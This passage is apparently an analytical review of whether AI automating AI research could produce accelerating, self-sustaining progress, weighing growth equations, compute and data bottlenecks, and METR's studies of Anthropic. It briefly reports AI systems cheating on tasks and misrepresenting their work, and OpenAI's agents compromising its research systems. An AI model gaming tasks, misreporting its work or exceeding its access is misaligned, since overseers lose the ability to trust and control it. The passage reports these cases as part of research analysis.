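If a model forgets what it learned from its work, that may matter less than it seems, because a company can train its next model on records of what the previous one tried. AI research suits this approach because, as Chan and colleagues point out, agents can quickly test a change and see whether it helped.

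### Reliability

Small error rates add up over a long project. If a project has 20 steps and an AI system gets each one right 95% of the time, it gets all 20 right only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, the figure is 82%. Real agents can catch and repair some of their mistakes, so this calculation is somewhat pessimistic. To replace researchers, an AI system would need to make so few uncorrected errors that people no longer had to check each piece of work.

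METR also publishes an 80% time horizon, the length of task at which a model should succeed four times out of five. For Claude Opus 4.6 it was about 1 hour 10 minutes, compared with 12 hours at 50%. At Anthropic, Claude clearly succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier, as judged by another Claude model.

Chan and colleagues add that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent what they have done. OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some of the company's research-debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. A model with a long time horizon therefore cannot necessarily do every task of that length.

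### Are present methods enough?

Researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues disagreed about whether today's methods can produce an automated researcher. Those at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path through gradual improvement, while academics more often expected to need conceptual breakthroughs. Compute came up as a possible constraint in 11 interviews, and data in five. Only two people clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

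The sample was small and not random, since only 25 of the 182 people invited accepted. Both camps may also be biased. Company researchers see progress early, but people who already expect rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, which have a commercial interest in bold predictions. Academics work in a culture that rewards criticism and has been shaped by decades of broken promises about AI.

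Genewein and colleagues discuss seven possible bottlenecks on the way to superintelligence. Three of them (too little data, costs that grow too fast, and research that gets harder) mainly concern how fast a loop could run. The fourth is the evaluation problem discussed above, and the fifth is deliberate slowdown, which is a matter of choice. The other two are doubts about the method itself. Large neural networks trained in today's way may not be enough, and AI trained on human writing may be able to recombine human concepts but not form new ones, a limit called the "abstraction barrier". Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that a model trained only on science from before Newton would arrive at general relativity.

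AI systems have since proved open conjectures in mathematics and computer science, but a proof may need no new basic concepts, so these results do not show whether the barrier exists. Even if it does, it may not keep AI from doing AI research. Genewein and colleagues attribute most past gains in algorithmic efficiency to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs. The barrier would matter more for how far AI could advance after taking over the research.

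### Benchmark scores and last year's limits

A high benchmark score does not prove that a barrier has fallen. Models' scores on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from low single digits to near-perfect in two years. Yet Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the group tried six models on its own real work tasks, and that none met the standard it expects of employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch's overall capability index. Benchmarks usually consist of clearly stated tasks with checkable answers, so they leave out much of what is still hard for AI.

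Once models have mastered the available tests, the remaining evidence can be weak. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy no longer distinguished between models, so the company's February 2026 risk report relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR (2026) objected that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and how Anthropic framed the questions. Anthropic's report had argued that Claude could not easily replace entry-level researchers, so relying on weak evidence can also lead a developer to miss that a barrier has fallen.

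The opposite mistake is to assume that AI will never gain an ability it lacked last year. In an earlier survey by Anthropic, most employees said that they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work to Claude. In 2025, a professor interviewed by Field and colleagues proposed writing 10,000 lines of entirely correct code as a milestone, because a system that could do this could rewrite most of PyTorch, a standard library for building AI. By 2026, according to Genewein and colleagues, AI had translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

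Rapid progress does not guarantee that the remaining barriers will fall. Anthropic allows that more compute and data might not produce good research judgement, although it considers a stall unlikely. The fact that AI cannot do something yet does not show that the limit is permanent. Anyone who claims that it is should be able to explain why present methods cannot overcome it, as defenders of the abstraction barrier try to do.

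### Barriers that people choose

People could also decide not to automate AI research even if they knew how. Chalmers would class this as a motivational defeater. A government or company can quickly impose or lift such a barrier, unlike a technical one.

So far, regulation has done little to hold back automated research. Chan and colleagues note that current reporting laws either do not adequately cover how companies use AI in their own research or do not specify what companies must report. Genewein and colleagues think that accidents or a public backlash could lead to stricter limits, but that competition between countries could override them. Local opposition to data centres, for example over their use of electricity, land and water, can delay new computing capacity, but it does not stop a company from automating research on the machines it already has.

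Support for restraint is growing within the industry. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a statement by about 1,337 AI company employees asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* later counted more than 1,350 signatories. The Decoder quotes Anthropic as saying that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause development. None of these requests obliges a company to stop.

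On 20 July 2026, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training. It paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August it also restricted work on its Astra model because early evidence suggested that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the compute OpenAI used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Compute for its other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline. A rule that restricts a single model may therefore do little to slow a company's research overall, unless it also limits how the company can use the freed compute.

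## When AI that improves AI would keep speeding up

If the remaining barriers fell and AI systems took over all of AI research, progress would probably jump, because a company can run many more AI systems than it can hire researchers. Whether progress then kept getting faster would depend on two opposing effects. Better AI enlarges the research workforce, but the easiest improvements come first, so each further improvement takes more work. Economists who study innovation have a standard equation for weighing these effects, and much of the debate about a software-driven intelligence explosion relies on it.

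### The growth equation

Chan and colleagues write the equation as follows:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software. Researchers usually measure it by algorithmic efficiency, so if A doubles, reaching a given ability takes half as much compute. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the rate at which A rises. E is research effort, measured as the effective number of researchers.

The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much additional researchers contribute. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the speed of progress, perhaps because some of them duplicate others' work. The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

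Acceleration here means a rise in the percentage growth rate. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives that rate:

growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

If the number of researchers is fixed and β is above zero, growth slows as A rises because the denominator gets bigger. A company has to keep hiring researchers to maintain the old rate.

Once AI does the research, however, E depends on A. If better software halves the compute that each AI researcher needs, the same machines can run twice as many. Better software may instead make training more efficient, giving the company more capable AI researchers rather than more of them. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective workforce grows in proportion to A in this case too, but they call the assumption potentially questionable, since nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a more capable one is worth. Under this assumption, E = kA in both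 cases, where k is a constant.

The AI research workforce could be very large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about ten trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one set of tests, AI models produced about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, whereas leading AI companies employ thousands. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower, and the estimate assumes that an expert-level AI researcher would cost no more to run than today's models.

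Substituting kA for E gives:

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β), where c = k^λ

Each time A doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and the greater difficulty of finding ideas divides it by 2^β. Growth therefore speeds up if λ is larger than β, stays constant if they are equal, and slows down if λ is smaller. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort, and growth speeds up when r is above 1.

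The table shows how much the outcome depends on whether r is above or below the threshold. In every row, β is 1 and the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months.

| λ | r | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 29 months | 11 years |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.5 months | 3 years 9 months |
| 1.4 | 1.4 | 11 days | 17 months |

When r is below 1, the software keeps improving, but ever more slowly. In the top row, it still becomes about a thousand times more efficient in eleven years, without any new hardware. Researchers often say that the process "fizzles out" in this case, which is slightly misleading.

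Ord also uses the letter r, but for 1 + λ − β, the exponent of A in dA/dt after the substitution. This exponent is above 1 exactly when λ/β is, but the two numbers can differ. If λ is 3 and β is 2, for example, λ/β is 1.5 and Ord's exponent is 2.

### How progress could become ten times faster in 17 months

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. When A doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2.64, but new ideas also become harder to find, which cuts the rate roughly in half. Growth is therefore 1.31 times as fast, and each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before.

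They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, which is an estimate of how fast software has recently been improving. The next doublings take 3.4 months, 2.6 months, 2.0 months and so on. After nine of them, the software is 512 times as efficient as at the start and the growth rate is more than ten times as high. The nine doublings together take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months. (If the doublings continued without end, they would add up to about 19 months and A would become infinite, which no real process could do.)

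The 17 months are counted from when AI has taken over all of the research, not from today. The example starts at today's pace, so it ignores the speed-up from going from thousands of researchers to millions. It also leaves out any limits from compute and data, which would slow progress. The result depends on the starting speed as well. One of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect has algorithmic efficiency tripling each year. At that starting speed, the first doubling would take 7.6 months, and progress would become ten times faster after about 29 months.

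The λ value of 1.40 is somewhat suspect because it implies that doubling the number of researchers would multiply progress by 2.6, whereas one would expect researchers to get in each other's way. Data on steady growth can be used to determine the ratio of λ to β, but not either value. If both were half as large, r would still be 1.39, but each doubling would take 87% as long as the last rather than 76%, and progress would take about 32 months to become ten times faster. Even an exact value of r would therefore show only whether progress accelerates, not how quickly, which depends on the difference between λ and β.

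### Estimates of r

To estimate r, researchers compare how fast a technology has improved with how fast the effort behind it has grown. If research effort doubles and the technology eventually becomes twice as good as it would otherwise have been, r is 1. If it becomes four times as good, r is 2.

The best-known study of this kind, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), covers other industries, such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, where keeping up the same rate of progress has taken much more research labour over time. This pattern only shows that β is above zero, which is compatible with r above 1, though sceptics such as Thorstad cite it against an intelligence explosion. Better maize does not add researchers, so agriculture had to recruit more people as its problems got harder, whereas AI that does AI research would enlarge its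 own workforce. Chan and colleagues note that the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold, and that a fully automated AI workforce could grow that much in months or years even at the current pace of efficiency gains.

Ideas also get harder to find in AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) among studies indicating that software progress would not accelerate if the research workforce stayed the same size. A software intelligence explosion would depend on whether the workforce grew fast enough to compensate for the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

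The values in Chan and colleagues' example come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), who estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, all above the threshold of 1. But the 90% intervals are wide, and two of them (0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71) include values below 1, at which growth would slow down. Only the interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, lies entirely above 1.

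Using data on AI companies, Cunningham and colleagues estimate a lower return. Around 2024, algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, but the number of staff and the compute for experiments also roughly tripled, which puts the return at 1. Because this estimate counts compute as part of the effort, the return would presumably be lower if the workforce grew but compute stayed fixed.

The estimates of r could be too high or too low for several reasons. One is that they come from years when companies were also greatly increasing their compute, and some software improvements help only at large scale. The transformer, for example, helps large models much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If the software gains depended partly on growing hardware, they would be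 smaller when only software improved, and the true r would be lower than the historical estimate.

On the other hand, most estimates cover only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They leave out later training and better tools for the finished model, which have both contributed a good deal. Also, even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. If so, more capable AI would add more to the effective workforce than the equation assumes, which would raise r.

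Errors in counting researchers could bias estimates of r in either direction. Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in each subfield. Language models have borrowed ideas from computer vision, so a narrow count misses some people who contributed to the progress, while a broad count includes many who did not. This distorts r if the miscounted groups grew faster or slower than the others. Existing estimates also track training efficiency, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on inference efficiency.

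The equation may also fail during an explosion, when growth would be many times faster than the few percent a year on which economists have tested it. And r cannot stay above 1 forever, because software will eventually run into computational and physical limits.

On balance, these estimates make acceleration after full automation plausible, and a little more likely than not if compute does not limit progress. They are too uncertain to support a stronger conclusion.

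### Whether the loop already sustains itself

All of this assumes that AI has taken over the research completely. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could already keep speeding up by itself, while people still do part of the work. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

returns to research × response of research to AI capability × response of AI capability to better algorithms > 1

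Each number is an elasticity, which gives the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The returns to research play the same role as r. The other two describe how much more capable AI becomes as algorithms improve, and how much more research gets done as AI becomes more capable. In Chan and colleagues' model of full automation, those two multiply to 1 because research effort rises in proportion to software quality, so the only remaining condition is r > 1. At present, a 1% improvement in algorithms presumably adds less than 1% to research effort, because AI is only one of several inputs.

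To quantify this condition, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates by combining many benchmarks into one score. In past models, tripling the training compute raised the score by about seven points. They assume that tripling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect, so improving efficiency by about 15% adds one point.

If returns to research are 1, the threshold is a 15% gain in research productivity per index point. A one-point rise that made AI research 15% more productive would in time make the algorithms 15% better, which would raise the index by another point, and so on. The gains grow from one round to the next if a point adds more than 15%, and shrink if it adds less. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so by this measure Anthropic would cross the threshold if switching to the newer model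 made its research at least 15% more productive.

The actual gain seems to be smaller. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, together with its coding agent Claude Code, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09 to the 16th power is roughly 4. Reaching the threshold of 15% per point would have required AI to make the staff more than nine times as productive.

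If the fourfold gain is real, the loop has about 60% of the strength it needs to keep speeding up. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain is very likely an overestimate. The calculation also combines figures from two models, since staff reported the fourfold gain for Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

The loop could also be stronger than 0.6. The 9% is an average over more than a year, during which AI became more useful for research. If productivity had risen by half over the first eight points, for instance, and the rest of the fourfold gain had come over the last eight, the early points would have added 5% each and the later ones 13%. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the returns are probably rising, and say their model does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Chan and colleagues conclude from the same work that the newest systems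 are probably approaching the threshold.

The assumption that returns to research equal 1 matters just as much. If returns were 1.9, the highest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, a gain of 9% per point would bring the loop to about 1.1, just over the threshold. But returns may have fallen recently. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort is now growing much faster than before, returns are below 1 unless algorithms are also improving much faster. Because so many inputs are uncertain, the estimate of 0.6 is better evidence that the loop was too weak over the past two years than that it is too weak today.

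### How much AI speeds up researchers

The least certain number in the calculation is the fourfold gain in productivity. As defined in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, such a gain would mean that Anthropic benefits as much from its AI systems as it would from having its technical staff work four hours for every hour they now work, in meetings and thinking as well as coding, without getting tired. According to the post, this is very unlikely. Technical workers in a METR survey reported that AI made them only 1.4 to 2 times as productive.

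Anthropic's code output suggests a gain of more than two. In the second quarter of 2026, each contributor there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, put this figure into several standard economic models, and in all of them coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He assumed that a line of code is still worth as much as it was before 2025. This may overstate its value, because code now takes so little effort to produce that staff probably merge some that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Other researchers at METR disagree with his conclusion.

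The futurist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam (2026) estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away". Cunningham and colleagues' numbers imply that it would need to be less than twice as strong. Naam uses their model too, so they disagree about its inputs.

Counting compute as an input to research is enough to produce a gap of that size. Cunningham and colleagues treat a fourfold gain in staff productivity as a fourfold gain in research effort, but they also point out that research depends on other inputs besides labour, mostly compute. They cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour counts for a third, making the staff four times as productive raises total research effort by a factor of only 1.6 (the cube root of 4). Spread over 16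 points, that is about 3% per point, a fifth of the threshold. If AI has only doubled the staff's productivity, the result is about 1.5% per point, less than a tenth of the threshold. Naam may have arrived at his range in another way, but any estimate that treats compute as a major input to research will be well below 9%.

Naam expects AI to progress very rapidly by the standards of nearly any other technology, and warns that he could be wrong because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. He argued in September 2026 that there were no signs of acceleration, but the evidence on that point changed within six weeks.

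### Signs that progress has sped up

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed study so far of how fast a leading AI company is progressing. A small team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on models, compute and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

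METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, though it thinks other causes played a larger part in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

METR's estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how it analyses the benchmarks. The estimate falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes models from other companies. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where AI was already strongest. Outsiders also cannot check the most important part of METR's reasoning because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information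 that could help other developers move faster.

A doubling would still be a large change. In August 2025, METR asked forecasters whether the growth rate of effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. The typical expert gave this a 20% chance and the typical superforecaster 8%. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

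### Why faster progress is not yet self-sustaining

A company can double its pace of progress without a self-sustaining loop if it keeps adding staff and compute. Anthropic and OpenAI have been adding both very quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year in 2023–2025 and that the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's speed-up, but that does not establish whether the speed-up would continue if compute stopped growing.

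A loop below the threshold multiplies the pace of progress by a fixed factor. Suppose new staff and compute alone would produce a certain pace, and the loop has half the threshold strength. The better AI that results adds half as much progress again, the improvement from that adds a quarter, then an eighth, and so on. The sum 1 + ½ + ¼ + … is 2, so the pace settles at twice what it would have been. This is Yudkowsky's chain reaction from the first section. In general, the pace settles at 1 / (1 − strength) times its original level, where strength is measured as a fraction of the threshold.

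| Strength of the loop (threshold = 1) | Eventual pace compared with no loop |
|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 (Naam) | 1.1 to 1.25 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.6 (Cunningham and colleagues) | 2.5 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |
| 1 or more | keeps rising |

In every row but the last, progress slows down again once the company stops adding staff and compute. A doubling is therefore about what a loop at half strength or a little more should produce, and METR's finding fits Cunningham and colleagues' estimate quite well. It fits Naam's less well, since a loop as weak as he describes would eventually speed up progress by at most a quarter. The table also shows that progress could become ten times faster with a loop that never sustains itself, as long as investors keep paying for more hardware. Chan and colleagues treat self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for an explosion because they consider only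 software, with hardware held roughly constant.

Naam could reply that a single large improvement in research methods can also speed up progress for a while. If coding agents suddenly doubled the effective workforce, and λ were 1, software would at first improve twice as fast. The growth rate would then fall back as ideas got harder to find, unless another improvement of this kind followed. A year of data from one company can't distinguish such a temporary speedup from a stronger loop.

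Even a loop that passed the threshold might not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the process until another part limits overall progress. If training a model involves two equally expensive steps and AI makes one of them a thousand times cheaper, the total cost falls by only about half, because the other step costs as much as before. Some parts also have little room for improvement. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient, however good the AI that rewrites it.

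The clearest sign of self-sustaining acceleration would be a company whose progress kept speeding up while its staff and compute stayed the same. No leading company is likely to hold both fixed voluntarily, so researchers have to estimate the strength of the feedback loop from its parts. To do that, they need to know how companies divide their research budgets between people, experiments and running AI systems. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on how much companies spend on running AI systems, which determines how much AI labour they are buying.

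## Compute, data, human tasks and waiting time as limits on the loop

The growth equation in the previous section measures research effort by the number of researchers. But researchers also need chips to test their ideas, data to train models, and time for experiments to finish. Some of the work may also still need people. If any of these inputs grows slowly and nothing can replace it, adding AI researchers eventually stops helping, even if r would otherwise be above 1.

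### Whether researchers can replace compute

Better software lets a company run more AI researchers, but it does not provide more chips. How much this matters depends on whether researchers' thinking can replace computing. Skilled researchers may learn as much from less compute by choosing more promising experiments and stopping failing ones early. To the extent that they can, labour and compute are substitutes. If the only way to find out whether an idea works is to run a large experiment, the two are complements, and most of a huge research workforce would be waiting for compute.

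Economists describe both possibilities with the constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is the compute available for experiments, L is research labour, and α is the weight on compute. The exponent ρ (rho) sets how well one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ). Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

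The table shows what happens if the number of researchers rises a thousandfold while compute stays the same, with equal weight on both inputs.

| σ | ρ | Pace with 1,000 times the researchers | Pace with unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 266 times faster | no limit |
| 1 | 0 | 32 times faster | no limit |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 10 times faster | 32 times faster |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 4.9 times faster | 5.7 times faster |
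| 0 | −∞ | no faster | no faster |

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the labour term L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, and the compute term alone sets a ceiling on the pace.

Economists have estimated the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and machinery in US manufacturing at about 0.7. If AI research were similar, progress on fixed compute could become at most about six times faster. Tom Davidson examines this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and reports that estimates from the wider economy imply ceilings from 2 to 100 times today's pace.

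### Two opposite estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first estimate of σ for AI research. They used 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. A company that can easily replace labour with compute should respond by buying far more compute per employee, and these companies did. The estimate was 2.58, which implies that labour and compute are strong substitutes.

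But the largest models also grew much larger over the decade, so experiments close to their size needed more compute. If researchers depend on such experiments, the input to measure is how many of them a company can run. The price of each experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, as we would expect if they could not substitute researchers for it. Using this measure, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at −0.10. In theory σ cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

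The data are too weak to decide between the two results. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute at most companies, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in the same year, in which final training runs took 10% of research and development compute and experiments took the rest. The higher value of σ also depends on how compute prices are calculated. With another method, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold, although Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check.

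If σ is below 1, a software-only explosion is possible only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

Even the middle case, in which σ is exactly 1, would greatly weaken the loop. *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates that compute makes up about two thirds of research spending. If compute stays fixed while AI labour grows, only a third of the returns remain. The paper's central estimates of r, 1.2 to 1.9, would then fall to between 0.4 and 0.6, well below the threshold for acceleration.

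### Reasons to doubt a low ceiling

Davidson thinks the manufacturing figures are weak evidence about AI research. They come from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply it by many thousands. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if all researchers were as good as a company's best employee rather than its median one. Over longer periods, firms reorganise production around whatever they have plenty of, so long-run estimates of σ are closer to 1. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganise in days or weeks.

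Davidson also points out that if algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic can reply that the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same, because the frontier moves too. Davidson answers that the world's capacity for such experiments has shrunk over the past ten years, since the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute, yet progress did not slow. This answer is weaker than it looks, because a leading company's own compute budget grew so much that it could have kept running hundreds of experiments at a thousandth of frontier scale, even if the world as a whole could run fewer.

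Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection in a comment on Davidson's post. Suppose an AI company had today's compute but employed only one slow researcher. With σ at about 0.7, the formula would imply that even billions of superintelligent researchers could make progress there only a few times faster than that researcher. Yet real companies already progress far faster than the lone researcher would. Greenblatt added that compute for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012, while research labour has grown by only three or four. If the two were poor substitutes, labour should have become a severe bottleneck by now.

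Davidson accepted this as a strong argument against the simple formula, but a weaker one against the version that counts near-frontier experiments, because the number of those experiments has not grown in the same way. He also noted that companies pay a great deal for both researchers and compute, so neither can be nearly useless at present. Greenblatt's best reply is another thought experiment, in which OpenAI's staff think ten times more slowly and its best researcher is only as good as its median one is now. The company would probably progress much more slowly. It would be a strange coincidence if better researchers stopped helping at exactly the level of OpenAI's current staff.

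That makes a ceiling just above today's pace unlikely, but it doesn't rule out one at ten or thirty times that pace. Davidson thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, and concludes that compute would probably not block the early stages of an explosion. In the table above, though, a thousandfold increase in researchers makes progress 32 times faster if ρ is 0 but only 10 times faster if it is −0.2, a loss of about two thirds of the speed within his own range.

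Much therefore depends on whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but that nobody knows whether they have to. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and further research could improve the methods for doing so.

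### Improvements that work only at large scale

Some of the most important software improvements do little for small models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an earlier estimate that training had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed innovations from a small model, alone and in combination, and measured how much more compute it needed to perform equally well. Even with generous allowances for improvements they could not test, they could account for a gain of less than 100 times at small scale.

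Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing progress when they compared models of different sizes. The transformer replaced the LSTM, an older type of network. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and about one twenty-ninth to reach a higher level. Extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, the switch from LSTMs to early transformers gives a 352-fold gain. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data, adds another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold total that the researchers can reconstruct.

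Researchers can therefore measure rapid algorithmic progress even when nobody is inventing anything. If a company trains the same kind of transformer at ever larger scale, the model's efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while its efficiency relative to an ordinary transformer stays the same. This kind of progress would stop if compute were fixed.

Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress favoured large scale but explain it differently. Companies were rapidly adding compute, so they had good reason to look for methods that worked well at the next scale up. If AI researchers had to work with a fixed number of chips, they would look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. No one knows whether enough such methods exist.

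The experiments were also small. The largest transformer had 29 million adjustable numbers, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to training runs many thousands of times larger than their own. They did not study the reasoning methods that became important after 2023. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, noted that AI had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which improvements of this kind cannot easily explain. He also thinks software may be improving tenfold each year, rather than threefold as usually estimated, which would raise r several-fold.

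Ho nevertheless expects compute to be a strong bottleneck, while Davidson doubts that the bottleneck is severe. Their estimates are still not very far apart. Ho gives about a 15% chance that software could improve 100,000-fold within a year, and Davidson gives a 10 to 40% chance of a similar gain without new hardware.

### Data from the internet, from machines and from the world

Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of AI progress. Developers can also pay experts to demonstrate tasks, but experts may have little to teach a model that outperforms them.

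In mathematics and programming, models can generate their own training data, because a computer can check their answers. AI research is partly like this, since agents can quickly test their changes. In biology, progress may depend on slow, expensive laboratory experiments with noisy results. More AI researchers could plan those experiments better, but they would still have to wait for living things to grow.

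Better data may also explain much of the recent progress in software. Ho's article for Epoch AI discusses researcher Beren Millidge's view that most of this progress came from cleaner text, synthetic data and training material aimed at particular skills. One such technique is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. Distillation can reproduce existing abilities with much less compute, but it needs a stronger model to learn from, so it does not help much in building the strongest model.

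Ho and Whitfill wrote in 2025 that a large role for data could make an intelligence explosion less likely, but in 2026 Ho raised the possibility that AI could cause one just by building better practice tasks for its successors. The effect is unclear and probably depends on the kind of data. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering web text gives a one-time boost, whereas AI systems might be able to keep producing new practice tasks. Producing these tasks would be easiest to automate in subjects where a computer can check the answers.

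### Racing ahead in mathematics and code

A loop that depends on automatic checking could produce very uneven AI. Cunningham and colleagues divide AI's abilities into narrow ones, which help improve algorithms, and broad ones, which matter for the rest of the economy but don't feed back into AI research. If the narrow abilities improve fast enough, progress in algorithms can keep accelerating while the broad abilities lag.

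Broad abilities would accelerate too if each improvement in algorithms kept raising them by about as much as the last, but this may not happen. Larger models and better training could be enough to surpass people at optimising code, for example, but not at practical work for which there is little training data. Mathematics and most software also have answers that a computer can check, so rapid progress might not be confined to AI research. Cunningham and colleagues imagine AI solving old mathematical puzzles and making breakthroughs in computational chemistry while progress in messier fields remains slow.

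Such an outcome could fit years of progress on AI research benchmarks into months without producing superintelligence. But it might not last, because a system that was superhuman only at AI research could discover how to make models learn from far fewer examples or keep learning while in use. That would remove much of the data shortage that had held back the other abilities.

### When some of the work still needs people

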